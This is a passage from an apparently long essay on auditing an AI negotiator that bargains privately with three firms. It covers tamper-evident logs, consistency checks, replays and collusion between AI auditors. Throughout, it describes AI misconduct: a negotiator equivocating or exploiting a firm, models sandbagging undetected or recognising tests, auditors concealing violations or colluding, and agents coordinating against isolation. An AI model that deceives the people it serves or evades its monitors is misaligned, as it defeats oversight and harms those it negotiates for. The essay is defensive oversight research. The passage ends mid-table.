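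A limit on wording also fails if the negotiator has another way to act. Yudkowsky notes that his perfect player is contained only as long as it can't reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The negotiator may have more ordinary options, such as choosing which firm to approach first, sending a proposal an hour before a board meeting, or influencing the engineers who write the reviews. The auditor's list of eight combinations would cover none of these unless the firms also fixed the order and timing of messages and kept the negotiator away from the engineers.

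Tight limits also make it harder for the negotiator to explore possible deals. If it can say only "accept" or "reject", it can't ask C whether it would take a larger share of the running costs in return for a smaller share of the construction costs. The firms may prefer to allow free conversation during this exploration and restrict the negotiator's messages only when it reports an offer or asks for a vote. The auditor would then have a short list of possible messages to check when the firms commit themselves, but the negotiator could already have shaped what they wanted by the time they voted.

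## Checks that do not depend on anticipating the strategy

An honest negotiator does not need two versions of its record, whatever its strategy. An auditor can check for a second version, and for several other signs of misconduct, without knowing what a dishonest negotiator hopes to gain.

### A record that nobody can quietly change

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a message. Changing one figure in the message changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second message with the same hash. If the negotiator publishes the hash when it sends a message, which cryptographers call a commitment, it can't later pass off a different text as the original. The software must add a long random string to each message before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash every plausible figure for A's limit and look for a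 match.

The web already relies on a large system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and a rogue certificate can let an attacker pose as that site. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes how authorities have to enter their certificates in public logs that anyone can read. The log's operator signs a receipt promising to add the certificate within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without enough receipts. Logging makes rogue certificates visible, though it doesn't prevent them, and several that Symantec had issued were found in the logs.

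The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. In a log of 1,024 entries, the operator can prove that a particular entry is included by supplying ten hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the root. A similar proof shows that the operator has added entries since an earlier root without removing or altering any.

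The three firms could set their software to reject any message from the negotiator that arrives without a receipt. The log would contain only hashes, so all three firms could see it. The texts would go only to their recipients and the auditor. The auditor would hash each text and look for the hash in the log. A logged hash with no matching text would mean that someone had withheld a message from the auditor.

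The log requires almost no computing, but it works only if every message goes through one channel, so it would miss a telephone call. The rule also depends on the recipient rejecting unrecorded messages, and B has little reason to reject an unrecorded tip about A. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) addresses a similar problem, secret deals between an auctioneer and one bidder, and calls an auction strongly credible only if no such deal could benefit both of them without the other bidders being able to detect it. A log of hashes doesn't meet that standard. A 24-hour delay would also be too long if A might sign this evening, so the negotiator should have to log each message before delivering it.

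### How comparison exposes equivocation

In the earlier example of equivocation, the negotiator tells A that the plant will last thirty years and tells C that it will last fifteen. The two messages have different hashes, but so would two honest messages with different wording. To make the hashes useful here, the firms could require a shared register with exactly one entry for each fact that concerns them all, such as the plant's lifetime. The negotiator would sign the register's root and prove to each firm that the entry shown to that firm belongs to that root.

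If the negotiator shows A a register that gives the plant's lifetime as thirty years and C one that gives it as fifteen, the roots will differ. A and C can discover this by comparing one short string, without telling each other anything else. They can also prove it to outsiders, because the negotiator has signed both roots. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) describes conflicting signed roots as strong evidence against a log, which anyone who receives them can recognise. If the negotiator puts both figures in a single register, the roots will match, but the auditor will find two entries for the plant's lifetime.

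The method fails if nobody compares roots, because the negotiator could keep a separate register for each firm, and each firm would still confirm that its own had only ever grown. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) therefore proposes witnesses, who check a log's roots on behalf of its users and can prevent a split instead of discovering it later. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), more than 3,000 participants sign each new entry, and even 1,000 of them colluding can't get two versions accepted. The three firms could require all three signatures on every root. The negotiator could then split the register only if every firm was willing to sign two versions, but any firm could stall the talks by refusing to sign.

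Treitz used an automated proof tool to establish what such comparisons can show. If browsers pass only roots to a monitor, the monitor can tell that a log has equivocated but not whether the hidden certificate was rogue. If they also pass on the certificates and receipts, the monitor can identify the guilty authority, even when the log is dishonest. Similarly, A and C can discover a split register by comparing roots, but the auditor has to read the messages to learn what the negotiator told them. Treitz also assumes that the monitor knows which certificates are genuine, whereas the firms' auditor can look up what B offered but may not know how long the plant will last.

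Passing on certificates reveals which websites a person visits, so Chrome does it only for users who agree, and only for a random selection. If the auditor reads a random share *p* of the messages and *n* of them are false, it will read at least one false message with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Reading 10% of the messages would give the auditor a 52% chance of seeing at least one of seven false ones, but only a 10% chance of seeing a lie about B's offer that appears in just one message. Since there are only 60 messages, the auditor should read them all.

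### Contradictions without an answer key

Even when the auditor doesn't know the truth, it may be able to show that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea for AI systems whose decisions people can't assess directly. The tester chooses related questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, whose correct answers must obey some rule. If *f* is the system, *P* the relation between the questions and *Q* the rule for the answers, the test is whether

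*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester may not know which.

One of their subjects was Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling can't change who should win, yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, a mistake any amateur could recognise. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced these failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

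The researchers tested language models that are now old, but the results show how such checks can behave as models improve. They asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4. On a harder check, which used conditional probabilities, GPT-3.5 failed in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on the first check fell to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A negotiator that has learned to pass one check may therefore still fail another, so the auditor has reason to keep some of its questions secret.

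Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, later measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Models that were more consistent by this measure tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation may not hold for a negotiator, because one that tells all three firms the same falsehood would be perfectly consistent.

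The auditor can look for contradictions between messages. Suppose the negotiator tells A that the $12 million plant will cost $400,000 for each year of its life, and tells C that it will cost $800,000 a year. Neither message mentions the plant's lifetime, but dividing $12 million by each figure gives lifetimes of thirty and fifteen years.

*FormalJudge* (2026) suggests that formal checks become more valuable as the capability gap widens. It tested a method that adds formal verification to language-model judging, using Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters both as deceptive agents and as judges. As the agents got larger, ordinary language-model judges became less accurate and the method's advantage over them increased. But the deceptions belonged to six known types, so the result doesn't show that the method works against a new strategy.

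Honest negotiators also make mistakes, so an auditor that finds a contradiction should first ask for a correction. Passing these checks is weak evidence of honesty. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no errors doesn't mean there are none, and an auditor that can ask only a few questions will find fewer errors than they did.

### Replaying the negotiation

The auditor can also test the negotiator's conduct by rerunning part of the negotiation with one fact changed. Fluri and colleagues did something similar with bail decisions. They created ten versions of each of 1,560 suspects, making the criminal record better or worse but keeping the age, sex and other details the same. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5 refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse, an error that can be detected without knowing the right decision.

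For the three firms, the auditor would take a saved copy of the negotiator, change A's stated limit from $6 million to $5.5 million, and see what the copy proposes. The auditor could also swap the names of A and C and leave every figure in place. The prices should then follow the figures, not the names.

Some movement in A's price is legitimate. If the firms have agreed on equal gains, a lower limit for A leaves less to divide, and all three firms share the loss. The table assumes B's and C's limits stay at $5 million and $4 million.

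| How the negotiator sets A's price | A's limit is $6 million | A's limit is $5.5 million | Fall in A's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | $5.00 million | $4.67 million | $0.33 million |
| In proportion to the limits | $4.80 million | $4.55 million | $0.25 million |
| As much as A will pay | $6.00 million | $5.50 million | $0.50 million |

If A's price falls by the full $500,000, the negotiator is charging A as much as A can afford. The auditor can establish this without knowing whether the negotiator uses flattery, selective truth or a method nobody has seen before. The auditor does need to know which rule the firms chose, because a price change alone is consistent with all three rows.

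It also needs many runs because language models don't always give the same answer. If A's price varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of $300,000, the auditor would need about 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a $500,000 fall from a $333,000 one.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran a large experiment of this kind, repeating the same markets with ten language models and changing only what each agent knew about the other side's values. In a game where two agents traded goods, total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8% when GPT-6 Sol agents knew the other side's exact values instead of only their ranking. The agents also made more counteroffers that increased their own gain while reducing the total. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same change raised total gains from 72.1% to 85.6%. An auditor therefore can't assume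 that a replay result for one model applies to its successor.

An unchanged price doesn't prove restraint either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents accurately recognised what the other side valued but didn't reliably use it to get better terms, and that opening figures strongly influenced the final agreements. If the negotiator opened at $7.5 million in every replay, A's price might stay high whatever its limit was, so the auditor should vary the opening figure as well.

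### If the negotiator recognises the test

A negotiator that recognises a replay can behave well during it. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, which suggests that this is a practical concern. If the negotiator normally charges A its full limit but recognises half of the replays and divides the gains equally in those, the average fall in A's price would be about $417,000 instead of $500,000. This halves the gap from the honest figure, so the auditor would need about four times as many runs to detect it.

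To make replays harder to recognize, the auditor can start each one from a real moment in the conversation, so that everything before the altered message is identical to what the negotiator originally saw. The altered figure has to be plausible and fit the rest of the conversation, and the copy of the negotiator must not be able to check the date or contact the firms. Starting from a real moment also means the auditor doesn't need simulated firms if it examines only the negotiator's next offer.

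The auditor should also run some replays with nothing changed. If the copies usually propose that A pay about $5 million but the real negotiator proposed $6 million from the same point, the real proposal may have been a fluke, or the copies may have recognised the test. One such gap is weak evidence, but the same gap in dozens of negotiations would be unlikely to arise by chance.

If the negotiator can't distinguish replays from real negotiations, it can't behave well only in the replays. But it may misbehave even if that means failing the test, just as the used-car seller kept hiding the fault after learning that it might be monitored.

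### Fixed forms, evidence and common offers

A negotiator that has to report every offer as a figure can still report a false one. The firms could prevent this by requiring the firm making an offer to sign, itself, a form stating the amount, conditions and deadline. The negotiator could forward B's signed offer of $4 million but not alter it. If B wanted to keep its offer secret, the negotiator could say nothing about it. If A ignored any claim about B that B had not signed, the negotiator could no longer invent a refusal by B to pay more than $3.5 million.

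The firms could apply the same principle to claims about the plant. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person accepts a model's claim only if it passes checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 20% and the checks fail independently, a false claim has at most a 0.8% chance of passing three checks. But three documents based on the same faulty engineering report would amount to only one check.

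An evidence rule also excludes true statements that nobody can document. For example, B's board may be nervous about costs, and A might want to know that. The rule doesn't prevent omissions either, since the negotiator can give good evidence for every fact it mentions and leave out others.

Showing the same draft contract to everyone prevents the negotiator from describing the terms differently to each firm. Auction theorists have studied this problem because an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately can invent competing bids. In an example from *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), the auctioneer waits for a bid of $10 and then pretends that somebody else bid $9. No bidder can detect this alone. The paper studies auctions in which any buyer can send a message to all participants. In the waste-water negotiation, B could use such a channel to deny a refusal that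 the negotiator invented, but B saves money by keeping quiet. Requiring B's signature would be safer, because the lie would then fail unless B actively supported it.

### What the checks reveal about the firms

This openness can expose the limits that the private talks were meant to protect. Suppose the firms agree on equal gains and everyone sees the draft, in which A pays $5 million, B $4 million and C $3 million. A knows its own limit is $6 million, so it gains $1 million. It can infer that B and C also gain $1 million each, so their limits are $5 million and $4 million. If A saw only its own price, it could still work out that the other two limits add up to $9 million.

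*Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that confidentiality and honesty can conflict. In its auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest value, and the seller questions each bidder privately. Suppose three bidders value the object at $100, $10 and $1. If the seller asks about high values first and works downwards, it never learns that the third bidder's value is only $1. But it learns that the first bidder would pay $100 before it learns that the correct price is $10, so it can charge $100 and imply that a rival was willing to pay the same. Starting low and working upwards allows an honest procedure if the seller has to sell, but the third bidder then reveals its value by dropping out.

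The theorem covers any fixed series of private questions with at least three bidders and three possible values. If the seller must not learn how far a losing value lies below the price, its first useful question must be whether a bidder has the highest possible value. Any other question would distinguish between low values, and the answer might turn out not to affect the result. A bidder who answers yes has revealed its exact value, so the seller can work out its later answers and charge it the highest price the rules could produce.

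The proof assumes that each bidder sees only its own messages and that the bidders have no common record. This assumption no longer holds if an auditor reads all the conversations or if the firms compare the roots of a log. The theorem is therefore a reason to give the firms some common record, because private observation alone can't guarantee both confidentiality and an honest price.

A common record doesn't have to be open to everyone. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' games, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, they demanded better terms than when they knew only how these ranked, and many profitable trades failed. Total gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4% to 62.1% with Grok 4.7. If the three firms published their limits to catch a dishonest negotiator, they might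 lose the plant.

### Secure computation and sealed auditors

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without revealing them to one another. Suppose the firms want to know whether their limits cover the plant's cost of $12 million. Each firm splits its limit, in millions of dollars, into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two computers. A splits 6 into 17 and −11, B splits 5 into −3 and 8, and C splits 4 into 9 and −5. The first computer gets a total of 23 and the second gets −8. These add up to 15, which is more than 12, so a deal is possible. Neither computer learns any firm's limit unless the two share what they received. Real systems choose the numbers more carefully and could reveal only whether a deal is possible, without the total.

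The same method could divide the gains by an agreed formula without the negotiator ever needing to know the limits. But it can't verify that A has given its true limit or hide what the result implies. In the equal-gains example, A could still work out the others' limits from the published prices. The method also doesn't help with a free conversation about pumps, where the firms have no formula to compute.

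The firms' behaviour can also reveal what the computation hides. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an insurance customer with a secret limit of $3,000 whose agent offers $2,600, $2,850 and then $2,950, which lets the insurer guess the limit. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, three prediction programs estimated the limit to within 5% of the possible range about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because its agents followed a formula that moved steadily towards their limit. Adding random variation to the offers reduced the programs' accuracy to between 32.5% and 40.2%, but it also reduced the share of negotiations that succeeded from 97.0% to 90.4%. It would also make the auditor's replays noisier.

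A sealed auditor would be an AI system that reads all three conversations in isolation and can send out only a few fixed verdicts. It could check free text, which is hard to do with secure computation. It could also stop a false message about B before A received it, so that A learned nothing from the correction. But each verdict can reveal some information. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no verdicts can pick out one figure from 1,024, so a firm that could control what triggers them might locate B's limit to within about $2,000 in a range of $2 million. The firms should therefore restrict the number of verdicts as well as their form.

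Telling an auditor to be discreet isn't enough to prevent leaks. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents in simulated negotiations leaked private information even when their instructions identified it as private. Those instructions reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models, but limiting an auditor to a fixed list of verdicts protects the firms even if the auditor is no more discreet than those models.

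Sealing the auditor doesn't improve its judgement, and it makes negligence harder to notice. Treitz found the same difficulty with certificate monitors. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent monitor ignored a rogue certificate or never received it. In an extended model, the monitor signs a receipt for what it has seen, so others can later prove its neglect. The firms could demand such a receipt from their auditor. It would prove that the auditor received the message about B's refusal, but not that the auditor understood it.

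### Experiments with AI mediators

Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement, but no published experiment seems to have had one AI mediator bargain privately with several people while an auditor checked its messages. The Habermas Machine, which partly resembles this arrangement, writes statements on a social or political issue for a group and ranks them by predicting what each member would prefer, according to Bergen and Kraus. Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* reports that participants could express their views privately, and that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants were looking for common ground between opinions, so they had no money to divide and no limits to protect.

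*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. In the first study, the researchers compared three frontier models as facilitators. In the second, they compared different styles of facilitation with having no facilitator. Each group had to agree on a joint donation, so nobody had to bargain over a private share of the cost.

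Bergen and Kraus's mediator prepared one student at a time, and they deliberately gave it no information about the other roommates. They suggest running it in parallel for every party. It also writes a report for a human mediator to use in the joint session. By counting affirming messages, the researchers found that its praise was excessive, a check that requires no theory of how praise might influence a negotiation. In a second study, new instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' share.

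If each of the three firms had its own copy of such a mediator, A's copy couldn't leak B's limit because it wouldn't have access to it. But it also couldn't discover trades between the firms. Someone would have to combine the three reports to find those trades, and the firms would then need to audit whoever combined them.

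## Auditors as capable as the negotiator

Logs, signed offers and replays can expose misconduct even if the auditor doesn't understand the negotiator's plans, but someone still has to judge whether a selection of true facts pushed Firm A towards a bad price. An auditor about as capable as the negotiator is better placed to do this. It can work out how it would get A to pay $6 million if it were the negotiator, then look for signs of that approach in the record. Under Engels and colleagues' rating formula, an overseer's odds of success also improve as the capability gap narrows.

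An auditor as capable as the negotiator may also make fewer false accusations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave low marks to models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Similarly, an auditor that misunderstands waste water treatment might report the negotiator's correct explanation as a lie.

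The easiest way to get an equally capable auditor is to run a second copy of the negotiator's model, but a copy is also the auditor most likely to share the negotiator's weaknesses.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of manipulative negotiations. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of the cases that got past the first, so both miss only 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

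*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 manipulative negotiations, 55 get past both auditors instead of 10. The second auditor still helps, since one auditor alone would miss 100, but it misses more than half of the cases it was there to catch.

Kim and colleagues compared the errors of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 13% and 33%, but that is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The figures also don't measure how often two models were wrong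 on the same question, so they don't give a value for *ρ*.

Choosing an auditor from a different company may not solve the firms' problem. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to, even after the researchers allowed for common developers and architectures. Company names are also an unreliable guide to whether two models will make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

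Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Their measure of similarity builds on a simpler one,

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

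where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two auditors who are each right about 90% of manipulative negotiations would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, which for equally accurate auditors is the same as the correlation in the earlier calculation. The firms could therefore estimate *ρ* by giving both auditors the same set of known cases. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

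Both studies used exam questions and older models. Nobody seems to have measured how often two current models miss the same manipulation in a negotiation. The calculation may also be too optimistic when the negotiator and auditor are the same model, because the negotiator can draft several messages, judge each one as if it were the auditor, and send only one it would approve. The 10% miss rate describes an ordinary sample of manipulative negotiations, not ones where the negotiator has selected its messages this way.

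### Favouring one's own kind

An auditor may also judge its own model's work too kindly. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models judging news summaries favoured their own, and linked this preference to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. It was hard to tell how much of this was bias, because a model might prefer its own answer when that answer is better, or choose a worse one because it can't tell which is better.

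Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations using cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with another model's poor answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. A judge that was merely confused would favour both poor answers about equally. After this correction, about half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. But some bias remained. On one set of questions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave its own worse answers an average vote of 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave the substitutes.

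The bias can extend to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. On average, judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges did. The effect was much the same when the researchers controlled for human readers' opinions. It shrank by 61% when they allowed for how predictable each judge found the text, so much of it may come from familiarity with a style of writing.

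Goel and colleagues found a similar preference among models with no family connection. Nine judge models, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even among equally accurate models. A large Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers note that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause.

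*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) extends the evidence to medical answers. All the judges placed their own answers higher than outside judges did, and two GPT judges showed the largest gap. However, one of the GPT judges gave its own answers lower scores than the outside judges did, while still ranking them above 93.7% of competing answers. If the firms tested an auditor for bias using scores alone, they could miss a preference that appears when the auditor has to choose between two accounts.

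Removing the negotiator's name from the record might help a little, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels about who wrote an answer can bias judges in either direction. But the negotiator's style would remain. Giving the auditor questions that leave little room for taste would probably help more. An auditor may favour familiar prose when asked whether the negotiator or A's adviser has the better argument, but it has much less room to do so when asked whether two figures match. If the firms need two arguments compared, they should request the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, because Awuni and colleagues' judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers changed places.

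### Paying the auditor to keep quiet

An auditor could also recognise misconduct and say nothing. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an economics working paper, Tirole (1985) argues that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. In his 1986 model, an owner employs an agent and a supervisor to watch it. The agent knows how easy its work is and can earn more if the owner believes the work is hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the work is easy. It can hide this proof but can't forge it, so the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

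The owner can prevent this by paying more for the proof than the agent can offer for hiding it. If silence is worth *G* to the agent and only a share *k* of a secret payment's value reaches the supervisor, the reward for a proven report has to be at least *kG*.

Suppose the company operating the negotiator would lose a $200,000 fee if the auditor proved misconduct. It would pay up to that amount for silence. If disguising the payment wastes half of it, the auditor's operator receives at most $100,000, so a reward of slightly more than $100,000 would make reporting more attractive than staying silent. If the auditor found proof in 5% of negotiations, the firms would pay an average of about $5,000 in rewards per negotiation. They could pay less if they made secret payments harder, for example by inspecting all dealings between the two operators.

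The firms could also reduce the amount at stake. A penalty of $50,000 would make silence worth only a quarter as much, but it would deter the negotiator's operator less. A harsher penalty would discourage misconduct more, but it would also increase what the operator would pay to hide it.

The reward works best when the auditor can prove what it reports. For example, it could prove that the negotiator misquoted B by showing two messages from the log. If the firms also rewarded an unsupported opinion that the negotiator had steered A, the auditor would gain from accusing honest negotiators, much as the critics trained to win learned to object to almost everything.

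Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, study a supervisor with this softer kind of information. If the supervisor didn't mind risk, the owner could let it keep the organisation's profit, so that it would bear the cost of any misconduct it concealed. A supervisor that dislikes risk needs some insurance, which weakens its reason to be honest.

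This solution doesn't work well for the three firms, because exploiting A doesn't reduce their total gain. The total is $3 million under both the contract in which A pays $6 million and the equal division. An auditor paid a share of the total would lose nothing by letting the negotiator exploit A. To prevent this, the auditor's pay would have to depend on how the firms divided the gain, so they would again need to agree on what was fair.

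The negotiator's operator might also pay the auditor to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. The exact comparisons in the firms' log would probably meet this condition, but a search for subtle steering might not. An auditor that never searches also leaves no hidden proof for anyone to discover later.

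### Coordination without payment

These models are about people and companies that want money, so they apply fairly directly to the operators of the two AI systems but less clearly to the systems themselves. An AI auditor's nearest equivalent to pay is the reward it receives in training, which the firms are unlikely to control. If the negotiator and the auditor had acquired the same hidden aim in training, the auditor might keep quiet without being paid to.

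AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone paying them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This doesn't show that an auditor would side with the negotiator it was checking, since an auditor has a different task. But it does mean the firms shouldn't assume that two systems are separate because they were instructed to work separately.

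### The auditor's own power

An auditor that reads all three conversations knows every firm's limit. If it is as capable as the negotiator, it could misuse that information just as effectively. It could tell A that a fair offer looked suspicious, or approve a misleading one. The firms might also trust it more than they trust the negotiator, because they appointed it to protect them.

Limiting the auditor to a few fixed verdicts would give it less room to persuade anyone but would also make its warnings less useful, as a similar limit did in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations. A compromise would be to let the auditor explain itself only by citing particular messages, and to send its explanations to someone other than the firms until the negotiation ends.

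That person would probably be less capable than the auditor. Appointing a still more capable system would create the same problem one level up, as in the chains of overseers. But the auditor's reports can be much easier to check than the negotiator's conduct. A comparable auditor might read 60 messages and find that two of them, far apart and differently worded, imply different lifetimes for the plant. A person of ordinary ability can read those two messages and do the division.

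The auditor's silence is harder to check, because it cites nothing. The firms could mix in some old negotiations in which they had planted misconduct. If the auditor was concealing one in five violations, the chance that it would let at least one of ten planted cases pass is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

An auditor that isn't colluding also misses some cases, so a single miss wouldn't prove collusion. The test fails if the auditor recognises the planted cases or withholds reports only for one particular negotiator.

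### Drexler's case for many separate systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can use very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. He argued this in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes giving separate systems the jobs of drafting plans, advising the people who choose among them, carrying them out and monitoring the results. Several systems would compete in most of these roles. Whether they collude would then depend on conditions that the designers can largely control. The first two columns of the table below summarise his conditions, and the third applies them to the three firms.

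| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What the firms could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Use several auditors |
| A plot that survives one defector | A plot that one defector can ruin | Let any auditor with documented evidence postpone the signing |
| Similar systems | Diverse systems, some with opposed aims | Choose auditors that make different errors and reward proven reports |
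| Free communication | Restricted communication | Prevent the auditors from contacting one another |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and limited visibility | Start each audit with no memory of earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge | Don't tell an auditor who else is reading the record |

Drexler's proposal has the advantage of not requiring any auditor to be trustworthy. If five auditors each have a 50% chance of joining a plot and decide independently, all five join only about 3% of the time, and any auditor that doesn't join can produce the evidence. The reward in Tirole's model is one way to create the opposed incentives Drexler wants, since an auditor that reports first would gain at the others' expense.

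If the five auditors are copies of one model, however, they may all decide the same way, and the chance that all of them join could be close to 50%. Choosing different models should help, but Kim and Goel and their colleagues found that even models from different developers share many errors, and that they share more as they become more capable. Although sharing errors doesn't necessarily mean sharing a willingness to collude, these findings suggest that the firms can't get much diversity just by buying from five companies.

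Yudkowsky's more fundamental objection is that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to expect that people could prevent them from cooperating. The systems might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason. They could also have different goals, as long as there was an outcome that all of them preferred to the one their designers wanted.

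Two systems with exactly opposed goals could not strike such a bargain, because anything one gained the other would lose. Firms can set opposed rewards, but they can't be sure that a trained system will value only its reward. An auditor rewarded for each proven report might still prefer to stay silent now in exchange for something it valued more later.

Drexler considers it a mistake to assume that capable systems will inevitably collude. He claims that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. His claim may be enough to justify research into such arrangements, but the firms need to know whether their own arrangement works.

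A negotiation also meets some of his conditions poorly. The negotiator deals with the firms over several rounds, and an auditor has to read what the negotiator writes, so the firms can't cut off communication in that direction. Pairing one negotiator with one comparable auditor is particularly vulnerable to collusion, because only two systems need to take part. Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to systems far beyond human ability. Today's models may fail to collude because of flaws such as inconsistency from one run to the next, but a safeguard that relied on such flaws would weaken as the models improved.

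### Combining a weaker and a comparable auditor

A weaker auditor is more likely than one as capable as the negotiator to miss an unfamiliar strategy or mistake a correct explanation for a false one. But it is easier for people to test and less able to misuse the secrets it reads. It may also be less likely to share the negotiator's errors, although the firms would have to measure this. The two kinds of auditor have partly different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

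Training experiments by Goel and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model gained more when the two models' errors were less alike. For comparison, they trained a version of the strong model on the true answers. Of the test questions that this version got wrong but the weak model got right, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels answered an average of 42.2% correctly. A weaker model can evidently contribute something that a stronger one lacks, at least on questions with known answers.

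How much a weaker auditor adds depends on its task. Suppose the firms have records of 2,000 negotiations, of which 100 are manipulative. A comparable auditor misses 10% of the manipulative ones and flags 5% of the honest ones. The table shows what happens when the firms add a second auditor and act on a report from either. A second comparable auditor has the same error rates as the first, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A weaker auditor's errors are independent of the first auditor's. If it judges the messages freely, it misses 40% of the manipulative negotiations and flags 10% of the honest ones. If it only makes exact comparisons, such as matching quoted offers with signed ones, it misses 50% of the manipulative negotiations but flags no honest ones.

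| Auditors | Manipulative negotiations caught, of 100 | Honest negotiations flagged, of 1,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparable auditor | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Two comparable auditors | 94.5 | 140 | 40% |
| A comparable auditor and a weaker one judging freely | 96 | 276 | 26% |
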